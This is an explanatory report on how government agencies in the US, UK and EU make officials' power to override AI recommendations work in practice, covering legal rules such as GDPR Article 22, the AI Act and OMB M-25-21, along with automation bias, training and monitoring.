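# Making human override of AI-assisted government decisions work in practice: override rights, training and monitoring

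## Officials, AI recommendations and the power to override

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which reports of child neglect need a visit, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail and which immigration case an officer opens next. Many of these are AI-assisted decisions, in which the system produces a score, a warning or a proposed outcome and an official makes the decision after seeing it. The official may be a caseworker, a judge, a police officer or a reviewer, and the affected person is whoever the decision is about.

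An override is an official's decision that departs from the system's recommendation in a particular case. Permission to override may be of little use on its own, so an override right also includes the means, information, time and protection an official needs to use it. Overriding is one part of human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as a person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

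Federal agencies in the United States listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec reports a 105% rise from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 69%, which implies a baseline of about 2,130. Some of the rise comes from changes in what agencies report. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mostly because it began to list research projects. The inventory includes pilots, planned systems and retired ones, and leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

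Agencies labelled 445 of the uses "high-impact". Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), that label applies when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is hard to judge whether an output meets that test when the AI informs a person who then decides. Government ordinarily uses AI this way, so the wording gives agencies some room to leave AI-assisted decisions out. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

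### From a score to a decision

The simplest output is a score. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that a request for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, is fraudulent. A score becomes a flag when someone sets a threshold. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, requests that score above the model's threshold go to DWP staff for review.

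A flag can also set the order of work without recommending an outcome. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a second model, which looks for signs of risk of harm in messages claimants send to their case managers. It searches for particular words and phrases, multiplies them by weights and marks a message urgent if the result passes a threshold. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports a volume of two million messages a month. Staff can add their own flags, which DWP can use to retrain the model, but they first have to read a message that the model did not mark.

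Other systems go further and recommend what to do next. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. According to a decision by the ICO, the British information regulator, IPIC applies business rules to a pool of records and recommends the next immigration action to consider. So it follows rules that people wrote, whereas DWP's models learned from past data. The official's position is much the same with both. The user guide, Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), has separate lessons on accepting a recommendation, rejecting one, placing one on hold and changing a decision.

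The newest kind of output is drafted text. In March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce a Google tool that reads the material from an unemployment appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that in testing the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed some documents. The director said the agency had fixed both problems. The referee has to check the draft's facts, law and conclusion, whereas a caseworker given a score has only one number to assess.

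All of these systems advise officials. When a system decides alone, its output takes effect without an official's involvement. The law draws its own distinction between the two, but in practice the difference is one of degree. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation", from a 2019 paper by Wagner, for decisions that a person formally makes under the influence of a system's recommendation. Its example is a tool that Durham police in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

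One office can also mix advice and automation. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the model works, describes a process in which an official decides every request that the model marks as high risk, while other requests can go through automatically. An official therefore sees any legitimate request that the model wrongly flags, but may not see a fraudulent one that it misses. DWP does not tell the official the risk rating or that a model made the referral, and it mixes in requests from a control group. This is unusual, since the official has no machine recommendation to agree or disagree with.

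### Four ways to intervene

People often use "human oversight" for four different powers, which belong to different people and repair different things.

An override changes the decision in one case, before or as it takes effect. A caseworker who rejects a wrong recommendation helps that claimant, but the next claimant with the same problem gets the same wrong recommendation.

Stopping the system affects every case at once, and senior managers normally make that decision. OMB requires agencies to discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum safeguards OMB sets. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration told federal auditors that by March 2025 it had retired, paused or never deployed each of the 21 uses on its 2024 internal list. The agency paused uses partly to check them against new executive orders,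 so a stop does not necessarily mean that anyone found wrong decisions.

Reviewing decisions afterwards can reveal patterns that are not visible in any single case. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged people of different ages with how often officials then confirmed fraud. The model flagged claimants in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, but those flags were less often correct. DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. Retraining may help future claimants, but not those whose payments were already delayed.

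OMB tells agencies to offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, and lists this separately from its requirement for human oversight. An appeal only works if the person notices that something is wrong and pursues it, and even then it may come too late to correct the mistake. In Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, explained that a Nevada district court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own on questions of fact. If a referee signs a ruling that rests on a fact the AI made up, the court may be unable to overturn it, so the referee's override could be the last real chance to get the fact right.

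### A benefits office with 1,000 recommendations a week

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations a week from an AI system, each either "pay" or "refuse". 900 are right and 100 are wrong. This proportion is realistic, since Nevada's contract with Google asked for a tool whose rulings state workers would judge correct nine times out of ten. An official decides every claim, and nobody in the office knows which 100 recommendations are wrong.

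If the officials accept everything, the office makes 100 wrong decisions a week, or 5,200 a year. Suppose instead that they override 60 recommendations, 40 of them wrong and 20 of them right. Three measures describe that week:

- The override rate, the share of all recommendations that officials override, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.
- The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, is 40 out of 100, or 40%.
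- The false override rate, the share of right recommendations that officials override, is 20 out of 900, or about 2%.

The office ends the week with 80 wrong decisions, 60 that its officials let through and 20 that they introduced themselves. The officials caught 40 errors, but because they also introduced 20, the total fell only from 100 to 80.

One of the 100 is a part-time cleaner whose employer has reported the same month's wages twice. The system adds the two entries together, finds an income above the limit and recommends refusing her application for support. The payslip she uploaded has the right figure.

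1. The claim arrives. A clerk could notice the duplicate entry at this point. Probably no one looks, because sparing staff that first reading is much of the reason for buying the system.
2. The system processes the claim. It could hand the case to an official without any recommendation, since the wage record and the payslip disagree. The EDPS recommends this for welfare systems when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. It also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, if nobody built in a way to hand over.
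3. An official opens the case and sees "refuse: income above limit". Opening the payslip would settle the matter. The obstacles here are a heavy workload, a payslip stored in another program and a screen that gives no hint of where the income figure came from.
4. The official suspects a mistake and has to decide whether to act on it. Managers can stop an override at this point without touching the software. When Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the authority to change its classifications, but according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.
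5. The official enters the override. The program needs to accept a different outcome and carry it through to payment, and many systems favour the automated result over manual input.
6. The refusal letter goes out, if nobody has stepped in. The cleaner can appeal, provided that the letter tells her enough to see what went wrong.
7. Months later, a reviewer samples old decisions and finds several claims with doubled wages. The office can then repair the system, reopen the affected claims or switch the system off.

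An official can override only at the third, fourth and fifth points, and all three have to go well. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at these points. Between 2016 and 2019 it matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients reported and sent out debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, while working under targets that rewarded the number of notices more than their accuracy.

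Checking also takes time. Nevada expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes to each appeal. At that pace, checking 1,000 claims a week would take 167 to 500 hours, or roughly four to thirteen full-time officials. An appeal ruling takes more work to check than a routine claim, so this is probably an upper range for the imaginary office. But an office that bought the system to save staff will be under pressure to spend less time on checking.

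### Why a person is there, and Bainbridge's irony

Governments keep an official in the process because an official may catch errors, may know circumstances that the data leave out, and gives the public someone to hold responsible. State-level AI policy in the US relies heavily on this idea. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares state policy with research on how people use computers, quotes recommendations from Georgia, New Jersey and Washington that humans stay involved. DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" in its advances model. The EDPS warns of a less flattering reason, that an agency can use the official to deflect blame for what the system does.

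This problem predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators who monitored automated industrial plants. Managers had installed automatic controls because they did the job better than the operators, then asked the operators to make sure the controls were working properly. Bainbridge saw two problems. Operators need to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or displays. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, operators cannot check its reasoning as it happens, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

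Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the person and the machine have the same information, and it weakens when the official knows something extra. Suppose officials in a benefits office, working alone, would get 150 of the 1,000 claims wrong. The system would then be better than they are on average, and an official who overrode it on general suspicion would do harm. But in the cleaner's case, the official can open a payslip that the system ignored, so the case for overriding does not depend on who is better on average.

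*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, uses a similar distinction. It argues that an official using a narrow tool does not have to check the tool's workings, only whether its output makes sense in the wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly means redoing the analysis, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save. The paper calls the usual human-in-the-loop promise incoherent for such tools. This seems too strong, since a 30-minute review would still save time on a Nevada appeal, which can take several hours by hand. The saving does vanish for the simplest appeals, which take 10 minutes by hand.

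*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, reports a near miss in social care. An interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the interviewee thought the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it. This is a single second-hand account, but it shows that there may be few checks between a bad draft and a decision.

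Bainbridge also worried that skill would be lost over time. The people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. Caseworkers who have only ever seen claims with a recommendation attached could similarly lack experience of assessing claims on their own.

The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola applied this problem to current US policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (May 2026), warning that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgment. In the benefits office, 1,000 signatures a week would show that officials were present, but checking whether they used judgment would require looking at what they did with the 100 wrong recommendations.

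Spatola reports that in his own research, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance later, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors once the guidance went wrong. If that carries over to government work, an office could look most successful, with fast decisions and few complaints from staff, while its officials were losing the ability to catch mistakes. Spatola's article is an opinion piece and gives no effect sizes, so it offers a reason to measure the effect but doesn't show how large it is. He asks agencies to check whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure, test whether staff still notice failures after long exposure, monitor over-reliance after deployment, train people in how they make decisions as well as in how to use the software, and make override rights work in practice.

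## When human involvement counts in law

Under data protection law, human review helps determine whether a decision counts as automated, and organisations also have to provide it, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils.

These roles give agencies different incentives. An agency that must provide human review has reason to show that its officials can intervene. But an agency can escape the rules on automated decisions by showing that its officials are already involved, which may leave the affected person with fewer rights. The cleaner from the benefits office, whose doubled wages led the system to recommend refusing her claim, could lose the right to an explanation of the system's part in the refusal if an official signed the letter.

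### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A government agency will usually need a law that authorises the automated decision.

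Under guidelines that European regulators completed in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines call for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. The lender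 could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate businesses, whereas a benefits office may run the model and make the decision itself. Even so, an official who sees only a score is in much the same position as the lender. The Court did not say how often someone has to follow a score before they draw strongly on it, and that rate alone would not settle the question. Officials in the benefits office follow 94% of recommendations, but they would still follow 90% if they checked every file perfectly, because 90% of the recommendations are right.

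The legal case is much easier when no human reviews the decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The authority investigated after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

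Her remark does not specify how good that review would have to be. In its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention, the same authority addresses cases where a person takes part but may contribute nothing. It tells organisations to consider the conditions of the review, such as whether reviewers have enough time and information to reach a different result.

### The AI Act

Under the GDPR, the issue is whether a person had a real part in a particular decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies build a system before anyone uses it. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

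Article 14 applies to providers, the organisations that develop these systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and notice malfunctions. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some say in what is sufficient.

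Article 26 covers deployers, such as the benefits office. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover much of an override right, because the provider has to build the means to override and the deployer has to give permission. Neither article mentions an official's time or protection from a disapproving manager, although "support" might include them.

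The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric traits. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use such systems in these areas, so much of their use could be exempt.

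None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which include most government systems. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

Agencies that want more specific guidance in the meantime could use the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The checklist has no legal force of its own and does not determine when the law requires oversight. The EDPS also warns that it is not a formal test of compliance, so an institution's answers do not establish whether it has complied with the law.

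### Britain since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. Organisations can now generally make them if they put safeguards in place. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists four of them: the affected person can learn about the decision, respond to it, challenge the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve.

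These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March, the regulator lists what it expects of the person involved. They should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change the decision;
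- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants organisations to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. An office that spot-checks one refusal in ten would be making automated decisions in the other nine cases. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the office should record what the reviewer did.

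An official who signs the cleaner's refusal without opening her payslip has the authority to change the outcome but has not considered the relevant data, so the refusal looks automated under the ICO's criteria. The cleaner would find this hard to prove because the office holds the record of what the official opened.

One of the ICO's examples seems to set a lower standard. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement without saying whether the manager checked that the clock was right or asked why the employee was late. A benefits office could cite this example to argue that an official only needs to read the system's income figure before signing. The final guidance would be clearer with an example in which the system is wrong.

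The draft also excludes some automated outcomes because they come from a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a business accepts. This exclusion might cover IPIC, the Home Office's rule-based immigration tool, but choosing the next step in an immigration case is very different from rejecting a payment card.

This guidance does not appear to be final. The consultation was due to close on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice will follow. Police forces need other guidance, because separate provisions cover data processing for law enforcement, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

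How organisations describe their systems may matter as much as the guidance. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, states that only 1% of British businesses that handle digitised personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024. According to the assessment, many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". The ICO infers that many systems retain some human involvement. This is probably right, but the organisations chose the labels themselves, and a label is weak evidence of how much anyone checks. In a survey of AI adopters that the ICO cites, 84% said they checked automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking.

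By November 2025 the government's public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools used in the public sector, including ones for benefit fraud, child maintenance and tax investigations. Central government departments have to register a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, even if an official makes the decision. So a claimant can sometimes find out that a tool exists and still have none of the four safeguards.

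### The duty to inquire

A claimant whom the safeguards don't cover can still challenge a decision under ordinary public law, for example by arguing that the authority failed in its duty to inquire, known as the Tameside duty.

The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan. When the case reached the House of Lords in 1976, Lord Diplock considered whether the Education Secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information to answer it. The order was unlawful because the Education Secretary knew about the teachers' threat but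 had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

Huq applies the same reasoning to AI-assisted decisions. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. It should inquire further the more it relies on the system. The benefits office would need to know how well its system handles claimants with duplicate wage reports, which it could not learn from the cleaner's file. Similarly, the law firm Browne Jacobson warns that a council using data from several sources may have trouble defending a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from.

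The duty has a serious limit. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court explained that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate for AI, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

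Huq's argument is persuasive for a persistent fault, but less so for a single mistake. An official who misses one duplicate wage entry has probably not acted irrationally. An office that knew its system counted people's wages twice, and kept following its recommendations without checking them, would find its decisions much harder to defend in court.

### Canada and California

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Its coverage therefore does not depend on whether a decision is "solely" automated, and adding an official to the process does not exempt a system. At the two highest of the directive's four impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

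California's privacy regulations are closer to the British approach. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions will have to meet new requirements, unless a human is sufficiently involved. That person has to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations apply to private businesses, but the condition about other information would be useful in government too, because an official who reads the recommendation carefully and looks at nothing else would not meet it.

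### What federal agencies in the US have to do

The main rules for US federal agencies are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. Four of these practices directly concern officials and affected people, and each leaves agencies some discretion.

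| Subject | What agencies must do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to high-impact uses, and have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm | OMB does not define what is suitable. The fail-safe applies only when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Training | Ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret and act on outputs and manage risks | The agency decides how often. Training "should", not "must", be specific to the system |
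| Monitoring | Test the AI and have people review it periodically for adverse impacts, including effects of changes after deployment | Testing and review apply "where feasible" |
| Appeal | Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal negative impacts | This applies "when appropriate", and the agency may extend an existing appeals process |

An agency could meet all four demands without knowing whether its officials catch errors. The required monitoring mainly covers the AI's performance and security, not what officials do with wrong recommendations. The requirement for "assessment" in training comes closest. An agency could meet it by testing officials on wrong recommendations, but perhaps also with a short quiz at the end of an online course.

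OMB's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt applied a fixed calculation, so an American version might not be covered, although it would do the same damage. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can waive individual requirements in writing. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not win a case merely by showing that an agency had ignored it.

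Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the required practices for each high-impact use or stop using the system. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had met the requirements for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which took them outside the requirements.

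NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories. Some of these departments handle immigration enforcement and federal policing, where a wrong decision can deprive someone of their liberty. They may have safeguards in place, but outsiders cannot check without the updated inventories.

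The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The original labels may have been overcautious, since an office assistant that helps staff write documents is not normally a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system takes much less work than testing it, and it removes the obligation to test.

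### If an official decides, do the safeguards apply?

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used the "principal basis" wording for more sensitive systems. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the department's reasoning. Froude is a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, and the article is an opinion piece. Its target is an argument that any agency could make:

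1. An official makes the final decision after seeing the AI output.
2. The output is therefore not a principal basis for the decision.
3. OMB's safeguards apply only if the output is a principal basis.
4. The safeguards therefore do not apply.

The statement about OMB's safeguards is correct. The statement that an official decides is also often correct, but it needs checking for each system because some processes, such as the one around DWP's advances model, let cases through without any official seeing them.

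The argument is weak where it infers, from the fact that an official made the decision, that the output was not a principal basis for it. OMB contradicts this almost directly: "A high-impact determination is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". OMB also wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. If an official refuses the cleaner's claim because of the system's income figure and a quick look at her form, the figure is still a principal basis. Adding an official cannot be enough to change that, because an agency would then become exempt from OMB's requirement for human oversight of high-impact systems as soon as it complied, and the requirement would make little sense.

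DHS seems to have used a looser version of the argument. According to Froude, the department said that several tools were not high-impact because it did not fully rely on their outputs. This test differs from OMB's because an official can rely heavily on an output without relying on it fully.

Froude's main example is Anduril's Autonomous Surveillance Tower, which scans the border, assesses whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS argued in its inventory that the system "merely alerts" agents when it spots something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that the alerts determine where armed officers go, because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, and that even an encounter with those officers can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

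DHS has a reasonable case. In a footnote, OMB accepts that an agency can use AI in a sensitive process without the output being a principal basis for the decision. An alert might work like a motion sensor, showing agents where to look but not whom to arrest. Once agents arrive, they can see who is there and ask questions. Froude also goes too far in arguing that people cannot unsee an AI output, so that it inevitably becomes part of the basis for what they do next. By that reasoning, every output that anyone reads would be part of the basis for a decision, and the word "principal" would no longer distinguish anything. The safeguards also take staff time, which an agency might better spend on systems that recommend an outcome.

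The alert looks like a principal basis for sending agents to a location, unless someone first checks the camera image, but probably not for an arrest, provided that the agents rely on what they find. DHS would need to defend the decision to send agents, but its explanation covers the alert and doesn't address that decision.

One way to test any such claim is to take away the output and see what evidence remains. An official who had read the cleaner's payslip and wage records would still have enough to decide her case, while one who had read only "refuse: income above limit" would have nothing. The agency's position may therefore be right for one official and wrong for a colleague.

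SCHUFA has no force in the US, but it makes the agencies' inference look even weaker. The Court of Justice was interpreting "solely", a much stricter term than "a principal basis", and still found that a score could count as a decision even though a lender acted on it afterwards. The Court was protecting an individual's legal right, and US agencies can fairly say that this reason does not apply to them. M-25-21 is an instruction from one part of the government to the rest, and agencies largely interpret it themselves.

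Some of Froude's criticism goes too far. The article states that DHS has declined to classify its AI immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, but FedScoop lists Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that agents use to identify people, among the department's high-impact uses. When an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact does not qualify, M-25-21 also requires it to publish a summary of that decision. Froude could dispute DHS's reasoning because the department had published it. But no independent body decides who is right. The department's own chief AI officer can revisit the decision, and OMB can ask to see it.

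### A legal duty to be aware of automation bias

The AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

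A provider only has to enable awareness of automation bias, and does not have to show that officials are less biased as a result. An official who knows about the bias can still accept the doubled income figure. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether lawmakers should have regulated the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it.

They also see a problem with enforcement. If an official accepts a wrong recommendation, a regulator cannot tell from that one decision whether the cause was bias, lack of time or a mistake any careful person would have made. It would need to compare how the official decides when the system is wrong with how the official decides without the system. Without such evidence, the regulator can check little more than whether the provider supplied a warning.

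Laux and Ruschemeier's other main criticism is that Article 14 puts the duty on providers, although the causes of automation bias include the setting in which people work. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent, trained people, but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable. Holding both accountable seems right for government, because a provider can design a screen that shows the cleaner's payslip beside the recommendation, but only the benefits office can decide how many claims an official has to finish each day.

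## What an override right must contain

A benefits office can give its officials permission to override in one line of a job description. The other parts of an override right take more work, and if one is missing, an official may still be unable to overturn the decision on the cleaner's claim. For example, extra time doesn't help if the payslip is in a program the official can't open.

| Part | What the office has to provide | Sign that it is missing |
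|---|---|---|
| Written permission | A job description saying that the official may depart from the recommendation, and guidance on when to do so | Officials check with a manager first, or disagree about whether they may override at all |
| Working control | A way to enter a different outcome on every claim, as easy to find as the button for accepting | Officials use workarounds, such as closing a claim and opening a new one |
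| Evidence | The records behind the recommendation and everything the claimant sent | Officials can repeat the system's figure but can't say where it came from |
| Time | A workload that leaves room to check doubtful claims fully | Officials miss their targets whenever they read a file properly |
| Protection | The same treatment for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance | Managers question officials about overrides and never about acceptances |
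| Effect | An override that reaches the payment and the letter in time, and that nobody reverses without telling the official | The refusal goes out anyway, or the next overnight run restores it |

An override right must cover the decision that causes the harm. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group whose members could see the problem, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

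A control can also appear on the screen but do nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "pseudo-option", gives the example of a stop button that malfunctions, and distinguishes it from an option that is real but unattractive. An override that requires a two-page form is unattractive but real, since the official can still fill in the form. Unattractive options probably cause most of the difficulty in government offices, and an inspector who only checks that the button works will miss them.

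### How the main frameworks compare

Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective when the person doing it has causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Permission, control and effect contribute to causal power, while evidence and time contribute to epistemic access. Self-control requires a job in which an ordinary person can keep paying attention.

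An agency cannot grant fitting intentions the way it grants access to a file. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person could have all six parts of the right. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper based on co-design workshops, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with bad ones.

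Staff intentions also depend on what managers reward. In Robodebt, staff who could in theory have stopped wrong debt notices followed their targets instead. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, but management set those targets and could have changed them, so it seems more useful to treat it as a lack of time and protection for staff.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a person is able to intervene and whether intervening is viable in the circumstances. Ability depends on authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with others. Viability depends on the effort, cost and risk of the intervention and the policies that govern it. For example, a senior caseworker with full authority is able to override a decision, but doing so may not be viable on a Friday afternoon when 30 claims are waiting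 and each override takes 20 minutes.

Both frameworks rest on argument. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that doing so showed where responsibilities were unclear. They did not measure whether using the template helped people catch more errors.

The EDPS checklist is the most practical of the three. Its questions cover whether the task description explicitly mentions overriding, whether the override commands are easy to reach, whether each shift has a maximum workload and whether the institution records and analyses every override. It also includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator pause the whole system over a suspected systemic fault without risk of reprisal.

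The checklist protects officials from reprisal when they stop the system, but it does not repeat this protection for overrides in single cases, which they would make far more often. In its longer 2025 paper, the EDPS recognises that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. An agency that uses the checklist should extend the protection to ordinary overrides.

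For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS also wants a tie-breaker process for when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence, with escalation to senior management where necessary. This is sensible if the official's decision stands during the review, but it would weaken the override right if the system's outcome stood instead. The official could then only ask for an override, and the cleaner would go without money until a manager replied.

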